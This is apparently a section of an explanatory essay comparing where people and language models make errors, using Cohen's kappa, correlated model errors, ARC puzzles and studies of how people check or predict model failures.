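- A model's wrong answers should be ones that people rarely give.

### Counting shared failures

One way to test the first prediction is to calculate the share of people and the share of models (or of one model's attempts) that got each question right, then check whether the two shares are correlated across questions.

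With only one answer from each side, researchers can count how often the two are right or wrong on the same questions. Some overlap is inevitable, since two people who each get 90% right will agree on most questions by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. If the two sides have accuracies *p* and *q*, then

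expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that people and models fail on exactly the same questions, 0 means that their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than expected by chance.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) provides a real example. People and the model Gemini 3 Pro answered 500 questions about a collection of 800 documents, using the same search engine. The published counts work out like this:

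| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 360 | 54 |
| People wrong | 53 | 33 |

Each side got about 83% right. They agreed on 393 of the 500 questions, or 78.6%, compared with 71.4% expected by chance. κ is therefore (0.786 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714), or about 0.25, close to the 0.24 that the paper reports. Both sides failed on 33 questions, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

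People and the best agents differ mainly in which questions they get wrong, although the paper's abstract says that they "succeed on largely different questions". Both got the same 360 questions right. Of the 140 that at least one side got wrong, both got only 33 wrong.

A κ of 0.24 looks less low when compared with κ between two people, which averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes. People may agree with each other more or less than this when searching documents. Still, pairs of models with similar accuracy scored about 0.43 in the document study, so the models had more in common with each other than with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people with 20 models on questions about pictures and found only modest agreement when people worked at their own pace. Disagreement among the people could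 not explain this result.

κ has two other limits. It counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers are different, so researchers need a separate measure of whether the answers match. It also can't prove that two errors have the same cause. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can work in different ways and always produce the same list. Low agreement is more informative, because two systems that used the same method should fail on the same items. In two of their experiments on recognising altered pictures, κ between people and the image-recognition networks of the time was close to zero, while the networks agreed with one another even more than people did.

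### Scattered or clustered

Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models, but the link is weak. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, the correlations between how hard a question was for students and how hard it was for models were 0.318 and 0.333 on the two exams, each with more than 3,200 questions. Correlations of that size account for only about a tenth of the variation.

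*The Shared Word* (2026) found a similar link in Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were correct and 18% of those on which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason why people had missed them.

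The prediction that errors don't cluster fits the evidence less well. In the document study, the four best systems averaged 92% on documents about events and 69% on those about media and publishing. A model can also fail a particular question every time, as most of Wunderlich's models did with the car wash riddle.

Different models also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they chose at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different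 companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Questions also differ in difficulty, so even unrelated models tend to fail on the same ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) acknowledges this. On three tests of what follows from a short text, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item per test. Some of those human answers may also be wrong.

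Each model's errors follow a pattern that other models largely share and people only partly share. Someone who expects the human pattern could easily mistake these errors for random ones.

Schneier and Sanders are more accurate about confidence, since most of the CogBattery models gave less informative ratings of their own confidence than people did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. This weakens the case for Schneier and Sanders's suggestion to ask a model the same question in several ways and combine the answers, which removes errors that vary between attempts but not errors the model makes every time.

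### The wrong answers that students choose

If models' errors were all as strange as those with the cabbages and goats, their wrong answers would rarely match people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested this on 3,202 school and college questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, that at least 50 students had answered.

When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49 to 59% of the time, depending on the model. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In an example from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of the students who get that question wrong pick the most common one. If that example is typical, the models chose the most common wrong option about as often as students do when they are wrong.

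Multiple-choice questions limit how strange an answer can be, though, because the question writer picks wrong options meant to be tempting. A model can't answer that cabbages eat goats unless that is one of the options.

### Programs that reproduce a wrong answer

Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) leave far more room for strange answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, compares wrong answers from a dataset of over 1,700 people with those of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort, for a total of four model configurations.

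In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common mistake is to colour the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

To find such rules automatically, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They showed another language model one wrong answer and had it suggest changes to a few lines of the program. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it produced that wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids. Poor suggestions therefore do little harm, because running the program shows whether it reproduces the wrong answer.

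| | Right on one attempt | Wrong answers that a program reproduced | Simplification, in points | Errors from the wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 | 43% |

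"Simplification" is how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than the programs the same procedure produced for right answers. In the last two columns, the models' figures cover only the 56 puzzles that every group got wrong at least once, while the figures for people cover many more puzzles.

People and models both tended to follow rules that were too simple. Both also settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples, which accounted for 21% of the human errors that a program could reproduce and between 20% (GPT-OSS at low effort) and 40% (Qwen) of the models'. The most common error in every group was using the wrong attribute, such as picking out a shape by its position instead of its rarity. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, which Oppenheimer and colleagues also saw in their survey participants. More effort made GPT-OSS's wrong rules less simple, which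 fits that explanation.

They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by how each program differed from the correct one. Given one human and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step, which may reflect ordinary lapses.

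For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers were right only 57 to 63% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Stronger models may make more humanlike errors, but these two also made fewer errors on the 56 puzzles (112 and 128, compared with over 200 each for the weaker two), so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and each model configuration's was only 0.30 to 0.34, almost the same as in the German medical exams. The configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82, but this range overstates the agreement between different models because three of the six pairs compare GPT-OSS with itself at different levels of effort.

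These two results are compatible because the classifiers compared errors only on puzzles that both people and models had failed. People and models tend to fail different puzzles, but when they fail the same one, they often make similar errors.

It is uncertain how far this applies to instructions. Solvers of ARC puzzles must infer an unstated rule, whereas a writer told to avoid commas already knows the rule. The researchers also removed answers that looked like slips, including blank grids, copies of the input, and grids with only one or two wrong cells. These made up about 16% of people's distinct wrong answers and are the human errors most like a stray comma.

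The error categories are also less certain than the programs. A language model assigned the categories. When the researchers planted errors of known types, the full procedure labelled at most 76% of them correctly. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that raters agreed far less on the type of a reasoning error than on whether the answer was right.

### Changing one word

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested everyday reasoning with 142 people and 46 models. One question was "The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", with "warmer" and "colder" as the choices. People and models nearly always chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the official answer was "colder", but both groups often still chose "warmer".

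Details that should make no difference also affected both people and models. Both were more accurate about the direction of a distant city than of a nearby painting after someone turned around. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, did poorly on the same categories of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89, but the match on individual questions within categories was weaker.

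Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group of 70 people some of the questions twice, those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong the second time.

The researchers argue that people and models both match a situation to familiar patterns instead of reasoning from an abstract model of the world. They tested this in models by switching off small parts of the attention mechanism. Some parts responded mainly to the objects in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the object parts made the models much less like people, while switching off the relation parts had less effect than switching off parts at random. Nobody can run that experiment on people, so the case for a shared cause is still indirect.

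Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so of stew. People who read that Ali has some stew and turns on the stove may assume Ali is about to heat it. Coffee on a table is probably there for someone to drink. A model trained on human writing would learn the same expectations. In that case, people and models both understood the story but disagreed with the researchers about what it implied, as some people did over the car wash.

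DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people, and matched people less closely because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Oh and Linzen (2025) describe a similar trend in reading in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. As models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, because they now predict words much better than people do.

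This appears to conflict with the ARC result and with the garden-path sentences, where stronger models tended to show the human pattern more clearly. Part of the difference is that Studdiford and Lupyan compared all answers, so a model that gets everything right looks unlike people, while the ARC analysis used only wrong answers. A model can therefore make fewer of the mistakes people make even as its remaining mistakes become more like theirs.

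### Guessing where a model will fail

People decide which tasks to give a model partly by guessing what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make those guesses. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

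For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer made no difference to the estimate. When it did, people were consistent enough that a small language model could learn to predict which answers would change their minds. People generalised much as they would about a person, so they took success at college physics as a sign of success at elementary mathematics.

A more capable model can be worse to use if people overestimate what it can do, as a hypothetical case in the paper shows. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided equally among them, it will get a third wrong.

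Using their data on how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues found that larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them. People have since had more practice with chatbots, and the models have changed, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

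Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people were also easier for models, but that users still could not safely rely on the larger and more heavily trained models in any range of easy questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warned researchers who use models in place of experimental participants not to expect a model's success to generalise as a person's would.

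### Having a person check the answer

When two parties answer separately and compare, they can catch errors they don't share. In the document study, people correctly answered 54 of the 87 questions Gemini got wrong, so a comparison would have flagged at least 54 of Gemini's errors. A second model that was equally accurate and had a κ of 0.43 with Gemini, which is typical for such pairs, would have got only about 41 of the 87 right.

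The comparison would also have flagged 53 questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and someone would have to decide which answer was right for each flagged question. That is much easier with evidence. People answered 99.4% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right pages, so it helps if a model cites the page it used.

But most checkers read the model's answer instead of working out their own, so a shared error is likely to get through. One participant in the document study had to say which types of trousers a workplace did not allow, found the dress code, and listed the ones it did allow. If a model made that mistake, a checker who also missed the "not" would see that the list matched the dress code and approve it.

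Errors that people wouldn't make are easier to recognise if someone looks at them. A checker with limited time will concentrate on the parts that seem difficult. But what people find difficult is a weak guide to where models fail, so some errors will be in parts that seem too easy to need checking. Checking a random sample as well would catch some of these.

A model used to check another model's answers can miss errors that the two share. Kim and colleagues had each model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

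For simple constraints, a check that requires no judgement avoids both problems. For example, a text search will find a forbidden comma after "However" that a person may miss.
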